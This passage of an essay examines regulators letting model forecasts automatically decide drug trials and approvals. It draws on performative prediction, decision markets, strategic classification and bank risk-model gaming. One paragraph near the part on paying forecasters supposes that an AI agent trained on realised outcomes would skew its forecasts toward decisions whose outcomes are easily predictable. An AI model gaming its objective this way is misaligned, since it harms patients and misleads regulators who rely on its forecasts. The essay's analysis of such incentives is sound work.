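The formula compares only approval and refusal, but a regulator can also ask for another trial. Waiting harms patients if the drug is good, though usually less than a permanent refusal would. Call the loss from delaying a good drug *w*, and suppose the extra trial would show for certain whether the drug is good. If we ignore the cost of the trial, the expected loss from waiting is *pw*.

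If the same drug has an accurate forecast of 0.93 and *w* is 0.2, the expected loss is 0.07 × 9 = 0.63 from approving it now and about 0.19 from waiting. Waiting is better, even though the forecast is above the 0.90 threshold. Immediate approval is better only when *p* is above *H* / (*H* + *w*), which here is about 0.98.

The chance to learn more can raise the threshold a great deal. The increase is smaller if the extra trial would be inconclusive, or if patients are likely to die before it ends. For a rapidly fatal disease, *w* may be almost as large as *D*, and the threshold moves back towards 0.90. A trigger that ignores the option of waiting would approve many drugs too early, particularly for slow diseases where a delay does little harm.

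Starting a trial requires a much lower chance that the drug is good. A first trial usually exposes only a few dozen people, doctors watch them closely, and researchers can stop if something goes wrong. Refusing the trial may mean nobody ever finds out whether the drug works. If testing a bad drug is only a tenth as bad as losing a good one, the threshold is 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9%. About 12% of candidates eventually win approval, so a typical candidate would pass, whereas a 90% threshold would block almost every first trial.

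A trial can be worth running even when the drug will probably fail, provided it is unlikely to hurt anyone badly. The imaginary rule for Model M therefore sets a strict limit of 2% on the chance of serious harm and no minimum chance of success.

Monitoring reduces harm only if there is time to react. In London in 2006, researchers gave six volunteers an antibody called TGN1412, a few minutes apart. All six suffered organ failure, although the drug had appeared safe in animal tests. If the researchers had treated one person and waited a day, they would probably have spared the other five. A rule that allows trials to start at a lower threshold should require precautions like this, because they make the lower threshold safe.

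### How many cases it takes to validate a model

Suppose a regulator will trust a model only if fewer than 1% of the products it permits turn out to be bad. If the true error rate were exactly 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% when *n* reaches 299. So even if the model makes no mistakes, the regulator needs about 300 resolved cases to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. If the model makes one mistake, the regulator needs about 470.

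The FDA approves around 50 new drugs a year, so 300 approvals would take about six years, plus the time to find out which were mistakes. By then the developer will probably have replaced the model, and its accuracy may also have declined in use. Showing only that the error rate is below 10% would take 29 cases with no errors. But a model whose true error rate is close to 10% would probably make at least one mistake in 29 cases.

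Those 300 cases should also resemble the ones the rule will cover. HINT's precision ranged from 0.58 for cancers to 0.86 for respiratory diseases, so a record built mostly on respiratory drugs would give a regulator too much confidence in the model's forecasts for cancer. Testing each disease separately would solve this, but for rare diseases 300 cases may never exist. Forecasts of Abaluck's AI disasters are even harder to test, since showing that an error rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 cases without a mistake.

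Checking calibration near the threshold also takes a lot of data. In the earlier example of a model that forecasts 0.93 when the true chance is 0.85, a regulator would need about 100 resolved forecasts at 0.93 to have roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting the error by the usual statistical standard. Even thousands of forecasts at 0.20 or 0.60 would add little to this test.

### Human mistakes and repeated mistakes

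It would be unfair to demand a 1% error rate from a model if human reviewers do much worse. How often reviewers are wrong depends on what counts as a mistake. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) followed 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Companies withdrew three (1.4%) for safety reasons, but 71 (32%) had at least one serious safety event after approval, usually a strong new warning or a safety notice.

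A new warning doesn't show that the approval was wrong. Some side effects are too rare to appear in a trial of a few thousand people, and patients may reasonably accept a risk if the drug helps them enough. But these figures also leave out good drugs that the FDA wrongly rejected and useless drugs, which can stay on the market for decades without injuring anyone. The human error rate for approvals could plausibly be close to 1% or far above it, so "at least as accurate as the FDA" isn't yet a usable standard.

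A better comparison would give a model and human reviewers the same applications at the same time, keep their answers separate and track what happens to the patients. This is the contest Hatch wants, applied to drugs. It would also show whether the model and the reviewers make different mistakes. If they do, a reviewer who sees the forecast might do better than either alone, which would support using the model to advise reviewers.

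A model and a group of reviewers could have the same error rate but make different patterns of mistakes. If a model underestimates liver damage from one family of chemicals, it will do so for every drug in the family, and every company that applies will wrongly get permission. Human reviewers can also all miss the same problem, since they follow the same guidance and talk to one another. But they differ in experience, and one of them may remember an earlier case or ask for another test.

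If a model makes 100 decisions with a 5% chance of error in each, it will make five errors on average. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is about two, so more than ten errors would be rare. If the errors have a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation is about ten. Many batches of 100 would have few errors or none, and an occasional batch would have 20 or 30. A regulator who had seen only the good batches would think the model was safer than it is.

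Combining several models helps if they make different mistakes. In the spring Metaculus tournament, the best AI system alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten scored around −2. Larger teams, which included weaker systems, did worse. But models trained on much of the same published research may share its gaps, and averaging their forecasts won't fill them. Shared errors also make validation harder, because 300 drugs from a few chemical families provide much less evidence than 300 independent cases.

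## Does a forecast stay reliable once it decides what happens?

In all the contests and benchmarks that measure forecasters' accuracy, the forecasts had no effect on the outcomes. In CT Open, for example, nobody cancelled a trial because an entrant expected it to fail. Under an automatic trigger, the forecast determines whether the trial takes place. This can make a forecasting system less reliable even if it started out well calibrated and nobody cheats.

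### Refused trials leave no results

A regulator that wrongly permits a trial finds out when somebody gets hurt, but one that wrongly refuses a trial gets no result that would show the mistake. Machine learning researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a "label" is the recorded outcome a model learns from. Banks have the same problem because they can't see whether the people they turned down would have repaid a loan.

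The missing outcomes distort the model when its developers retrain it. Suppose drugs come in families of similar compounds, and in many families the true chance that a trial causes serious harm is 1%, below the 2% limit. The model starts with results from 30 trials in each family and uses the share that caused harm as its forecast. In about 26% of these families, at least one of the 30 trials causes harm. The forecast for those families is then at least 3.3%, so the rule stops all further trials in them. Without new trials, retraining can't correct the forecast.

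Forecasts that are too low get corrected over time. A family with no harm in its first 30 trials gets a forecast of 0%, which is too low, but its trials continue and their results gradually raise the forecast. The model began with errors in both directions, but most of the errors that remain are overestimates. Retraining after every trial would make this worse, because the rule would then shut out any family with a harmful trial in its first 50, which is about 40% of families.

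A better model would use data from other families and make this mistake less often, but it would still get no data on the families it had wrongly excluded. The regulator could easily miss the problem, because it can check forecasts only for the trials it permitted.

Past decisions by human reviewers can distort a model in the other direction. Suppose 100 drugs share a worrying chemical structure. Reviewers let 20 of them into trials because extra animal tests looked reassuring, and one of the 20 caused serious harm. Of the 80 they refused, 24 would have caused serious harm. The true rate is 25%, but a model trained only on completed trials, without the extra animal test results, would estimate the risk at 5% because reviewers had kept most of the harmful drugs out of trials. If the model replaced the reviewers and the limit on risk were 10%, as it might be for drugs against a fatal cancer,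 all 100 would enter trials.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Even when researchers record an outcome, the forecast may have altered it. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative if it influences what it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A forecast of where crimes will happen can have the opposite effect if police go there and deter them.

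A forecast can affect a trial's outcome by changing what people do, although it can't change whether a dose is toxic. Investors may abandon a drug with a poor forecast, and if the trial then runs out of money, it can be recorded as a failure. A forecast of danger may lead researchers to take precautions.

Suppose a model gives a planned trial a 6% chance of serious liver injury. For any forecast of 2% or more, the rule requires a lower starting dose and frequent blood tests, which reduce the risk to 1%. Over many trials with a 6% forecast, injuries therefore occur in only 1%. The model looks badly wrong, although its forecasts triggered the precautions that prevented most of the injuries. If its developers retrain it on these results, it will forecast 1% for the next trials, the rule will no longer require the precautions, and the risk will return to 6%. Retraining it on those trials will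 bring the precautions back. No single forecast can be right here, because the risk is 1% after any forecast of 2% or more and 6% after any lower one.

Perdomo and colleagues describe this kind of feedback mathematically. They write θ for a model's settings and *D*(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when people act on that model. Ordinary machine learning assumes that *D* is the same whichever model people use. If it isn't, the model's average loss, or error, on the data it brings about is its performative risk:

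PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(θ).

Here *Z* is a case with its outcome, and ℓ is the loss on that case. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of any available model. A performatively stable model is the best one for the data it produces, so retraining on those data gives the same model.

The main example is a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. As an illustration, suppose an event's chance is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 70% raises the true chance to 74%. Retraining changes the forecast to 74%, which raises the chance to 74.8%. With further retraining, the forecast and the true chance converge at 75%, which is the stable forecast.

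The optimal forecast is about 83%, even though the event then happens only about 77% of the time. Its expected Brier score is 0.183, slightly better than the stable forecast's 0.188. The high forecast pushes the event closer to certainty, which makes it easier to predict, and this improves the score by more than the forecast's error worsens it. "Optimal" here refers only to how well the model predicts. If the event is the failure of a drug trial, the model improves its score by causing more failures. A regulator who wants to help patients would have to include patients' outcomes in the loss, along with the model's accuracy.

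Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss has a suitable shape and a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. A later survey, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), gives the condition as ε < γ/β, where ε measures how much the data change when the model changes, γ how sharply the loss curves around its lowest point, and β how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Automatic triggers fit this condition poorly because moving a forecast from 1.9% to 2.1% can turn a permission into a ban. The condition might hold if few cases were near the threshold, but it fails in the liver example, where the forecasts swing back and forth forever.

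Convergence would not guarantee a good model either. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) warns that stable models can be much worse than optimal ones. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models are close together under conditions similar to those for convergence, so the danger is greatest where forecasts have large effects. In an extreme case, a model could predict that a whole class of drugs will fail, causing investors to withdraw and all the trials to collapse. The model would then be stable and perfectly calibrated, even though nobody had learned whether the drugs worked.

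In all these examples, the forecast affects the outcomes but leaves the mix of cases unchanged. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) calls this outcome performativity in its review of the field. Companies may also redesign their applications to get a better forecast, which is a separate problem.

### A conditional forecast is not the effect of a decision

A model trained on past trials might predict more injuries from drugs with very low starting doses. Researchers choose low doses for drugs that worry them, so the prediction could be accurate even though lowering the dose makes any given drug safer. A rule that used this prediction to set doses would raise them for the most dangerous drugs.

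Markets can produce the same error. A conditional market estimates P(*A* | *B*), the chance of *A* when *B* happens, but a decision requires P(*A* | do(*B*)), the chance of *A* when somebody makes *B* happen. For example, people with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that taking the vitamin reduces the risk of death a little at most. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, argues that this problem ruins Hanson's plan to let conditional markets choose policies. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made the same objection in 2015.

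Hanson has answered that the market should make the decision, so that the decision can't reveal anything the traders don't know. Dynomight replies with an example of two coins. Coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B is a trick coin, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads and a 41% chance that it always lands tails. For each coin, traders can buy contracts that pay $1 if it lands heads. The organisers flip the coin whose contract has the higher price and refund all bets on the other.

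Coin A is the better choice, but a trader who expects others to discover which way coin B always lands should pay more for B. If B always lands heads, its price will rise, the organisers will flip it, and the trader will win. If it always lands tails, its price will fall, the organisers won't flip it, and the trader will get a refund.

Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market and revealed the secret 24 hours before the close. According to a passage from Dynomight that Hanson quotes in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, traders bid B far above A, as predicted, but by the close the prices were right because everyone knew which kind of coin B was.

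Dynomight then changed the design so that the error could last until the decision. Each day, the organisers draw a number from 1 to 30. They close the market on a 1 and reveal coin B's secret on a 2. Before either number comes up, each is equally likely to come first, and a B contract is worth about 74 cents. If the 1 comes first, the organisers flip B, the worse coin. In this example, the mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point. But even if B had only a 45% chance of landing heads, its contract would be worth about 62 cents, still more than A's.

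Hanson accepts these calculations but calls the flaw minor. He says the bias appears only when somebody decides using information that arrived after traders set the price, and he advises against doing that. If nobody knows when the decision will come, he would run a new market before each possible moment, with waiting as a third option. A contract on flipping B now would then be worth 59 cents, because its buyers couldn't count on a refund if bad news arrived later.

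This is a good reply, but it would be hard to apply in drug regulation, where new evidence arrives constantly. A safety report from another country could appear after traders had set their prices and before the regulator acted. Hanson's sample rules for futarchy also average prices over two weeks, to avoid acting on a brief error. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he recommends measuring prices over a short, known period and paying traders more for information just before that period begins. A longer period filters out more random errors but gives new information more time to arrive.

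So8res, commenting on Dynomight's post, raised a different objection. Traders can safely overpay for an option only while it seems unlikely to win, since they expect a refund. Whoever pushes it into first place has to believe it is the best option. In So8res's example, a market on cancer treatments includes amputating the left leg, which would be best only if certain scans had unlikely results. Traders might bid its price too high, but they would stop before it won. So the market could still rank the best treatment first even if many of its prices were wrong. Dynomight agreed that a trader who knows they are making the last bid should be honest, but worried that everyone would then wait until the last moment.

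So8res is probably right that this limits the damage when a market only has to pick the best option. An automatic trigger with a 2% or 90% threshold uses the number itself, so a correct ranking isn't enough. If a contract on a drug's success trades at 92 cents because traders expect a refund if bad news arrives, the drug would pass a 90% threshold even though its actual chance of success may be lower.

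### Paying forecasters to be honest

Dynomight also offers a proof that no payment formula can make traders always bid their true beliefs if the market cancels bets whenever the final price is too low. Two traders may agree completely about the cases where bets stand but disagree about the cases where the market cancels them. They expect the same payments for the same bids, so no one can tell from their bids who is right about the cancelled cases.

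*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) examines a related problem in markets where experts take turns changing shared forecasts for each option. Each expert's pay depends on how much their changes improve a forecast's score, but a forecast is scored only if the decision-maker chooses that option. Experts therefore earn more when the decision-maker chooses the option whose forecast they improved most, even if that option is bad.

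Suppose a regulator can allow one of two treatments and will pick the one with the higher forecast of success. The market forecasts are 0.70 for A and 0.40 for B. An expert agrees about A but knows that B's chance is 0.10. If the expert reports this honestly, the regulator picks A, so B's forecast is never scored. The expert hasn't changed A's forecast either, and therefore earns nothing for reporting honestly.

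The expert could instead report 0.05 for A and 0.10 for B. The regulator would then pick B, and the market would pay the expert for correcting B's forecast. If B's real chance of success is 0.10, the old forecast of 0.40 has an expected Brier score of 0.18, and the new one has 0.09. The expert gains 0.09 on average, while patients get a treatment with a 10% chance of success instead of one with a 70% chance. The expert has this incentive even without being paid by B's maker or caring which treatment wins.

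The lie is risky if anyone else can respond, because another expert could raise A back to 0.70, get it chosen, and expect to gain about 0.42 at the liar's expense. The problem is worst when the liar makes the last report or is the only one who understands the treatments.

Othman and Sandholm first analysed this problem in 2010. They showed that a decision-maker who always picks the best-looking option can pay a single expert in a way that reveals which option is best, but that no scoring rule gives every expert in a market an incentive to report honestly under that decision rule. Chen and colleagues extended the second result to any decision rule that gives some option no chance of being chosen. If the regulator will never pick B, an honest expert who thinks B has a 10% chance of success earns the same as one who thinks it has a 90% chance, so the payments can't reward the more accurate belief.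 An automatic trigger that refuses every drug on one side of a threshold is such a rule. A flat fee would remove the reason to lie, but it would also pay careless forecasters as much as careful ones.

The solution is for the regulator to give every option some chance of being picked, and to divide the expert's payment by the probability of the option that is picked. Suppose the regulator picks the leading treatment 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. An expert who corrects B's forecast from 0.40 to 0.10 and leaves A in the lead has a 10% chance of receiving ten times the usual payment, so the expected gain is 0.09. The gain would be the same if B were in the lead, so the expert has no reason to influence the choice. Pushing A's forecast down to 0.05 to put B in the lead would cost the expert 0.42 on average and gain nothing.

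If B has a 1% chance of being chosen, the market multiplies its payments by 100. As that chance approaches zero, the decision-maker's largest possible bill grows without limit. Experts whose reports make the forecast worse would also owe 100 times the usual penalty. Chen and colleagues assume that experts care only about their average earnings, but many people would refuse such a bet. Their result also assumes that the experts have no outside interest in the decision, which would exclude a drug company's employees and shareholders.

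*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) argues that decision-makers can avoid the impossibility result by using several forecasters and scoring them together. This approach could suit AI systems, since running a second one takes few extra resources. It would probably be less effective if the systems shared training data and made the same mistakes.

A statistical model that simply fits past data has no incentive to distort its forecasts. But if developers trained an AI agent to maximise its score on whichever outcomes occurred, training could favour forecasts that led to decisions with easily predictable outcomes. The agent would then have the same incentive as the human expert, even without being paid.

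### What random decisions would cost

Randomisation also helps with missing outcomes and misleading conditional forecasts. If a regulator randomly permits one in twenty of the trials it would otherwise refuse, those trials show what would have happened in the others. Developers can count each of them twenty times when they retrain the model, for the same reason that Chen and colleagues scale their payments.

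Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 applications a year and the rule refuses 200. Permitting a random 5% of the refusals would allow ten trials a year. If each had, on average, a 10% chance of seriously injuring someone, about one trial a year would do so. The volunteers could consent, but they would have to know that the regulator would normally have refused the trial based on its own model's forecast.

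Hanson proposes a less harmful kind of randomisation, in which the system randomly rejects about 5% of the changes it would otherwise accept. He reasons that skipping a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one. The formula for approval thresholds supports this for drugs. With the nine-to-one losses from the earlier example, randomly refusing a drug with a 95% chance of being good adds an expected loss of 0.5. Randomly approving one with a 30% chance adds 6, twelve times as much.

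Refusing drugs at random would still harm patients. At the FDA's usual rate of approvals, a 5% lottery would block two or three new drugs a year, most of which would probably help people. Random refusals are also less informative than random approvals. They can show how patients do without a drug the model would approve, but not whether the drugs it rejects would have worked.

### Smaller experiments on refused drugs

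A regulator could limit the lottery to close calls. If it permitted ten trials a year with forecasts between 2% and 4%, and those forecasts were roughly right, it would expect a serious injury in one trial about every three years. The lottery would include the unlucky drug families with forecasts of 3.3%, but such a family needs another 21 trials without serious harm before its forecast drops below 2%. If the family has ten applications a year, that would take about 40 years with a 5% chance of permission for each, or about four years with a 50% chance. The lottery would therefore have to permit a large share of close calls, and the regulator would still learn nothing about a safe drug with a forecast of 30%.

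For drugs further from the threshold, the regulator could allow a much smaller trial that gives a low dose to one volunteer at a time. This could show that the model had badly overestimated a common, fast side effect, but it couldn't detect rare injuries or show whether the drug worked. The precautions would also affect the result, as they did in the liver example, so a safe outcome at a low dose wouldn't prove that the original trial would have been safe.

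Missing outcomes are less of a problem for drug approvals than for trial starts. A company whose drug fails to win approval can usually run another trial, and the results may show that the refusal was wrong. The rule could require the regulator to fund such trials for a random sample of refused drugs, since companies will otherwise choose the ones they expect to succeed. This would be expensive, but patients would receive the drug only in a supervised trial with a comparison group.

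Human overrides could also provide some of the missing data, because the regulator would learn the outcome whenever an official permitted a trial that the model would have stopped. But officials would permit the trials that looked safest to them, so the results would make the refused trials as a whole look safer than they were. If some officials were more lenient than others, assigning similar applications to them at random would reduce this bias.

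Another remedy is to make a separate forecast for each possible decision. For the liver drug, the model would give a 6% risk for the original plan and a 1% risk with a lower dose and frequent blood tests. The regulator could then require the precautions without making the first forecast look wrong, as long as someone recorded which plan the researchers followed. Abaluck's pause rule applies this idea by requiring an estimate of the risk if work resumes, and the new Colorado River guidelines use simulations of Lake Powell under several possible releases.

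Nobody can calculate the effect of a blood-testing schedule on liver injuries as directly as engineers calculate a lake's level. A model could learn this effect from trials that assigned different schedules at random. Every volunteer could get at least the usual safety checks, so these trials would be much easier to justify than randomly permitting trials the model predicts would be dangerous. But if the rule always required the extra precautions, the forecast for running the trial as originally planned would remain untested.

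## Can applicants or forecasters manipulate the result?

The models in the last section made errors even though no one was trying to manipulate them. Once a score determines whether a company may sell a drug, the company has a good reason to learn what raises the score, and raising it may be much easier than making a better drug.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that picks promising applicants by counting their parents' books, because children from homes with many books tend to do well at school. If parents found out, they could fill the attic with books nobody reads. The count would then stop predicting how well applicants do, because the extra books wouldn't change the children.

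Hardt and colleagues model manipulation as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting cases. Contestant sees the rule and can use resources to alter a case before Jury judges it. Jury wants to judge each case as it was before the change. Contestant will alter a case whenever acceptance is worth more than the resources needed to change it.

Suppose a regulator wants to approve drugs whose true score is at least 90. Approval is worth $50 million to a company, and each extra point costs $10 million to fake. If the cutoff is 90, every company whose drug has a true score between 85 and 90 will fake the missing points. If the regulator knows these costs, it can raise the cutoff to 95. Companies will then fake the missing points only for drugs with true scores above 90, so the regulator approves the drugs it originally wanted to approve.

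This works, but a company whose drug honestly scores 92 now has to spend $30 million on faking to get the approval the drug deserves. It also works only if faking costs every company the same. If a large company can fake a point for $5 million, it can lift a drug from 85 to 95. Moving the line to 100 would stop that, but it would also block a small company's drug that deserves a 92.

Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to learn near-optimal rules for certain kinds of cost. In a test on spam from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even with poor estimates of the spammers' costs. For costs in general, they proved that no efficient method can reliably get close to the best rule, assuming P ≠ NP, a standard conjecture in computer science. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves a related result for rules that are only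 the best among similar rules. Both results concern worst cases, and a regulator would be happy with a decent rule. Not knowing what it costs companies to fake a point is probably the bigger obstacle.

### A better drug or only a better score

Applicants can manipulate a forecast without lying. Suppose Model M gives a planned trial a 3% risk of serious harm, above the 2% limit. The company could lower the starting dose, which is what the regulator wants. It could instead move the trial to hospitals where staff rarely ask volunteers about side effects. If the model learned from hospital records, its forecast will go down, but the volunteers will be in as much danger as before.

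A model that forecasts whether a trial will succeed has similar weaknesses. Switching the trial's main goal from longer survival to tumour shrinkage might raise the forecast from 45% to 75% without any change to the drug. Excluding patients with kidney disease might also raise it. This exclusion is harder to judge, because it protects those patients if the approval also excludes them but misleads their doctors if the approval covers them.

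A rule could deal with this by limiting each permission to the patients the forecast covers and fixing the acceptable endpoints for each disease. But researchers who develop a better endpoint would then have to wait for someone to amend the rule.

A company can also run slightly different versions of a trial plan through the model until one passes, and it can do this without making any false statements. Suppose the trial's true risk is 3%, and the model's forecasts for these versions vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. Each version has about an 8% chance of a forecast below 2%. If the company tries ten versions and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 55%.

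The regulator could limit the number of attempts, but a company with its own copy of the model can privately test as many versions as it likes. A better defence is a second model that the company can't query, with errors unrelated to the first model's. A version that passed the first model by luck would have an 8% chance of passing the second.

Requiring trials to pass both models would also block more good ones. A trial with a true risk of 1.5% would be wrongly refused about 42% of the time, compared with 24% under a single model. The regulator could reduce these refusals by averaging the two forecasts, but it would give up some of the protection.

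If hospitals ask volunteers few questions about side effects, the regulator could get data directly from medical records, as the FDA's real-time trials are beginning to do. That makes it harder for a company to alter the data, but it doesn't help if nobody recorded the side effect. To find unrecorded side effects, inspectors would have to visit some sites at random and interview volunteers, which is slow and intrusive.

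Large fines can make up for infrequent inspections when a company has lied. Suppose hiding injuries wins a permission worth $100 million, and inspectors check one application in twenty. Even if a company that gets caught also loses the permission, the fine has to exceed $1.9 billion to make lying unprofitable, which is more than most small biotechnology companies could pay. If inspectors check one application in four, the threshold falls to $300 million. Fines can't deter a company from choosing convenient hospitals if the rules allow it.

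### Banks that graded their own loans

Governments have given private predictions legal force in banking for decades, so the question of manipulation is not purely speculative. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors suffer. Under the Basel II standard, which Germany introduced in 2007, large banks could estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year using their own models, provided supervisors had approved each model first. A lower estimate meant the bank needed less capital.

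*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses the gradual introduction of the new rules to study how the banks behaved. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans under the new rules and others under the old ones. The bank estimated default risks for both, but only the estimates for loans under the new rules affected its capital.

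Some companies had borrowed from two banks, with one loan under each set of rules, so both banks were forecasting the same event. For the same company in the same year, the estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower than the ones that didn't. At a typical level of risk, this reduced the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

The banks seem to have known that the low estimates were wrong, because they charged at least as much interest on those loans as on others. Those loans also performed at least as badly. The underestimates were largest at banks that were short of capital, which had the most to gain, and larger where the rules let banks estimate more of the inputs themselves. If regulators had used actual default rates, the required capital for these loans would have been €34.7 billion (76%) higher.

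The underestimates were mostly in new loans. For loans made in the year after the reform, default estimates fell short of actual defaults in 2010 by about one percentage point more than for loans made in the year before it. When an existing loan moved to the new rules, its estimate barely changed, so the banks don't seem to have simply lowered their old numbers. A model could therefore look accurate when supervisors approved it, then get worse because bankers now had a reason to make the loans whose risk it underestimated. A drug model validated on past applications could deteriorate in the same way.

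Behn and colleagues acknowledge that other explanations are possible, but bad luck and the financial crisis are hard to blame for the low estimates because the study makes comparisons within single borrowers. They don't calculate whether the reform did more harm than good. Banks that adopted it increased their lending by about 9% relative to the others, which may have helped their customers.

American evidence supports the same conclusion. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, looked at large loans that several banks had made jointly, with each bank reporting its own estimate of the borrower's default risk. Banks with less capital reported lower risks. Across a portfolio, the difference could reach one percentage point, enough to improve the portfolio's capital ratio by as much as a third.

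Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, compared banks' trading losses with the level of loss that each bank reported it should exceed on only 1% of days. When a bank's capital fell, its losses exceeded that level more often in the following quarter, especially when the whole financial system was under strain. To test whether incentives were responsible, they used a jump in the Basel penalties that makes underreporting more profitable for some banks than for others.

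A regulator can count the bad trading days at the end of each quarter. Defaults take longer to appear, and drug injuries can take longer still, so a drug company could benefit from an optimistic forecast for years before anyone had the data to challenge it.

A later review, *Model-Based Capital Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2025), favours simpler rules such as a leverage ratio, which requires the same share of capital for every loan. This leaves banks little to manipulate, but they then need as much capital for a very safe loan as for a risky one, and the risky one pays more interest. The later Basel standards compromise by letting banks use their own models but not letting their total risk-weighted assets fall below 72.5% of what the standard method would give.

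Drug regulators could use a floor too, such as a minimum number of treated patients that no forecast could replace. They should also run the model themselves, because letting companies forecast the safety of their own drugs would repeat the Basel experiment with less frequent feedback. Even then, the company would still supply much of the data.

### Credit ratings and the "regulatory licence"

Using an independent forecaster may not solve the problem. Credit rating agencies were supposed to be independent. They grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, and for decades US rules gave those grades legal effect. For instance, some funds could hold only highly rated bonds, and banks and insurers needed less capital to back them.

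In *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?*, the law professor Frank Partnoy (1999) argued that these rules had turned a good rating into a "regulatory licence" that let investors buy a bond or hold less capital against it. Borrowers would pay for that licence even if the rating contained no useful information, so an agency could be wrong repeatedly and still keep its customers, as long as the law recognised its ratings.

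*Did Government Regulations Lead to Inflated Credit Ratings?* (Behr, Kisgen and Taillard, 2018) compares Moody's ratings from before and after a 1975 change that made the ratings of a few approved agencies much more important in US regulation. Companies that got a given rating after the change were more likely to run into financial trouble than companies with the same rating before it, so Moody's standards appear to have fallen.

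The credit rating agencies' worst failures came in the 2000s. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) reported that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were eventually downgraded. That figure alone doesn't prove that Moody's inflated its ratings, because a housing crash would have led to downgrades even if the ratings had been honest.

*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) examined 916 collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of debt that banks divide into safer and riskier slices. A leading rating agency used a model to calculate how large the AAA slice could be, but its staff often allowed a larger one. They tended to add more when the model's figure was lower, and the deals with the biggest additions later suffered the worst downgrades. Because these staff overrode a model in their customers' favour,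 adding human judgment to a drug model wouldn't automatically prevent manipulation.

Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which ordered federal agencies to replace references to credit ratings in their rules with other standards of creditworthiness. This removed much of the regulatory licence, but regulators still needed a way to tell safe bonds from risky ones. US bank regulators turned to country risk scores from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, for loans to foreign governments. Those scores may be less open to commercial pressure, but they're crude.

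Changing who hires the forecaster may be enough to prevent manipulation. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. In a two-year experiment, the researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. A drug regulator could likewise assign forecasters at random, pay them from a common fund and check some of their forecasts. It would have to pay for the checks, and companies couldn't choose the forecaster with the most experience in the disease their drug treats.

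### Should the model be public?

An applicant can't easily game a model it doesn't understand, so a regulator may want to keep the model secret. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, kept parts of its stress tests secret for years. In these tests, it simulates a severe recession each year, with high unemployment and falling asset prices, and projects how much each large bank would lose.

Since 2020 the projection has helped set each bank's capital requirement. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) gives the formula for the "stress capital buffer." The buffer is the bank's capital ratio at the start of the test, minus its lowest ratio in the simulated recession, plus a year of planned dividends. A bank that starts at 12%, falls to 9% and plans dividends worth 0.5% has a buffer of 3.5%. The bank must hold this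 on top of the ordinary minimum or face limits on payouts to shareholders.

Suppose a bank has $100 billion in risk-weighted assets, including $20 billion of loans that would lose 8% in a recession. The Fed's model correctly predicts this loss, but it wrongly predicts that a second type of loan would lose only 5%, when it would also lose 8%. If the bank switches all $20 billion to the second type, its projected losses fall by $600 million and its required buffer falls by about 0.6 percentage points, even though the bank is just as risky as before. If every bank found this mistake and made the same switch, a bad year for the second type of loan would hurt them all at once.

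Michael Barr, a Fed governor, predicted this kind of adjustment in an April 2025 statement (Federal Reserve, 2025). He also expected banks to use the public comments to point out where a model overestimated their losses, but not where it underestimated them. If the Fed fixed only the mistakes it heard about, capital requirements would steadily fall.

The industry replies that changing your business in response to a known rule is normal. *Stress Testing and Star Chambers*, from the Financial Services Forum, which represents large banks, argues that banks should reconsider housing loans if a regulator decides that housing is risky. That's right when the regulator has measured the risk correctly, but in the example above it hasn't, and the bank profits from the error. The Bank Policy Institute, another industry group, calls worries about gaming "misplaced or significantly overstated." The German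 evidence gives some reason to doubt this claim, although those banks built the models themselves and had far more room to manipulate them.

Secrecy makes it hard for banks to plan, because their requirements can jump for reasons they can't see. It also keeps outside experts from finding mistakes in the equations. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Fed governor Waller (2025) expected openness to improve the models and increase confidence that the process is fair. Hardt and colleagues add that secrets leak and that outsiders can often work out a rule from its results. Large banks get new results almost every year and can afford to study them closely.

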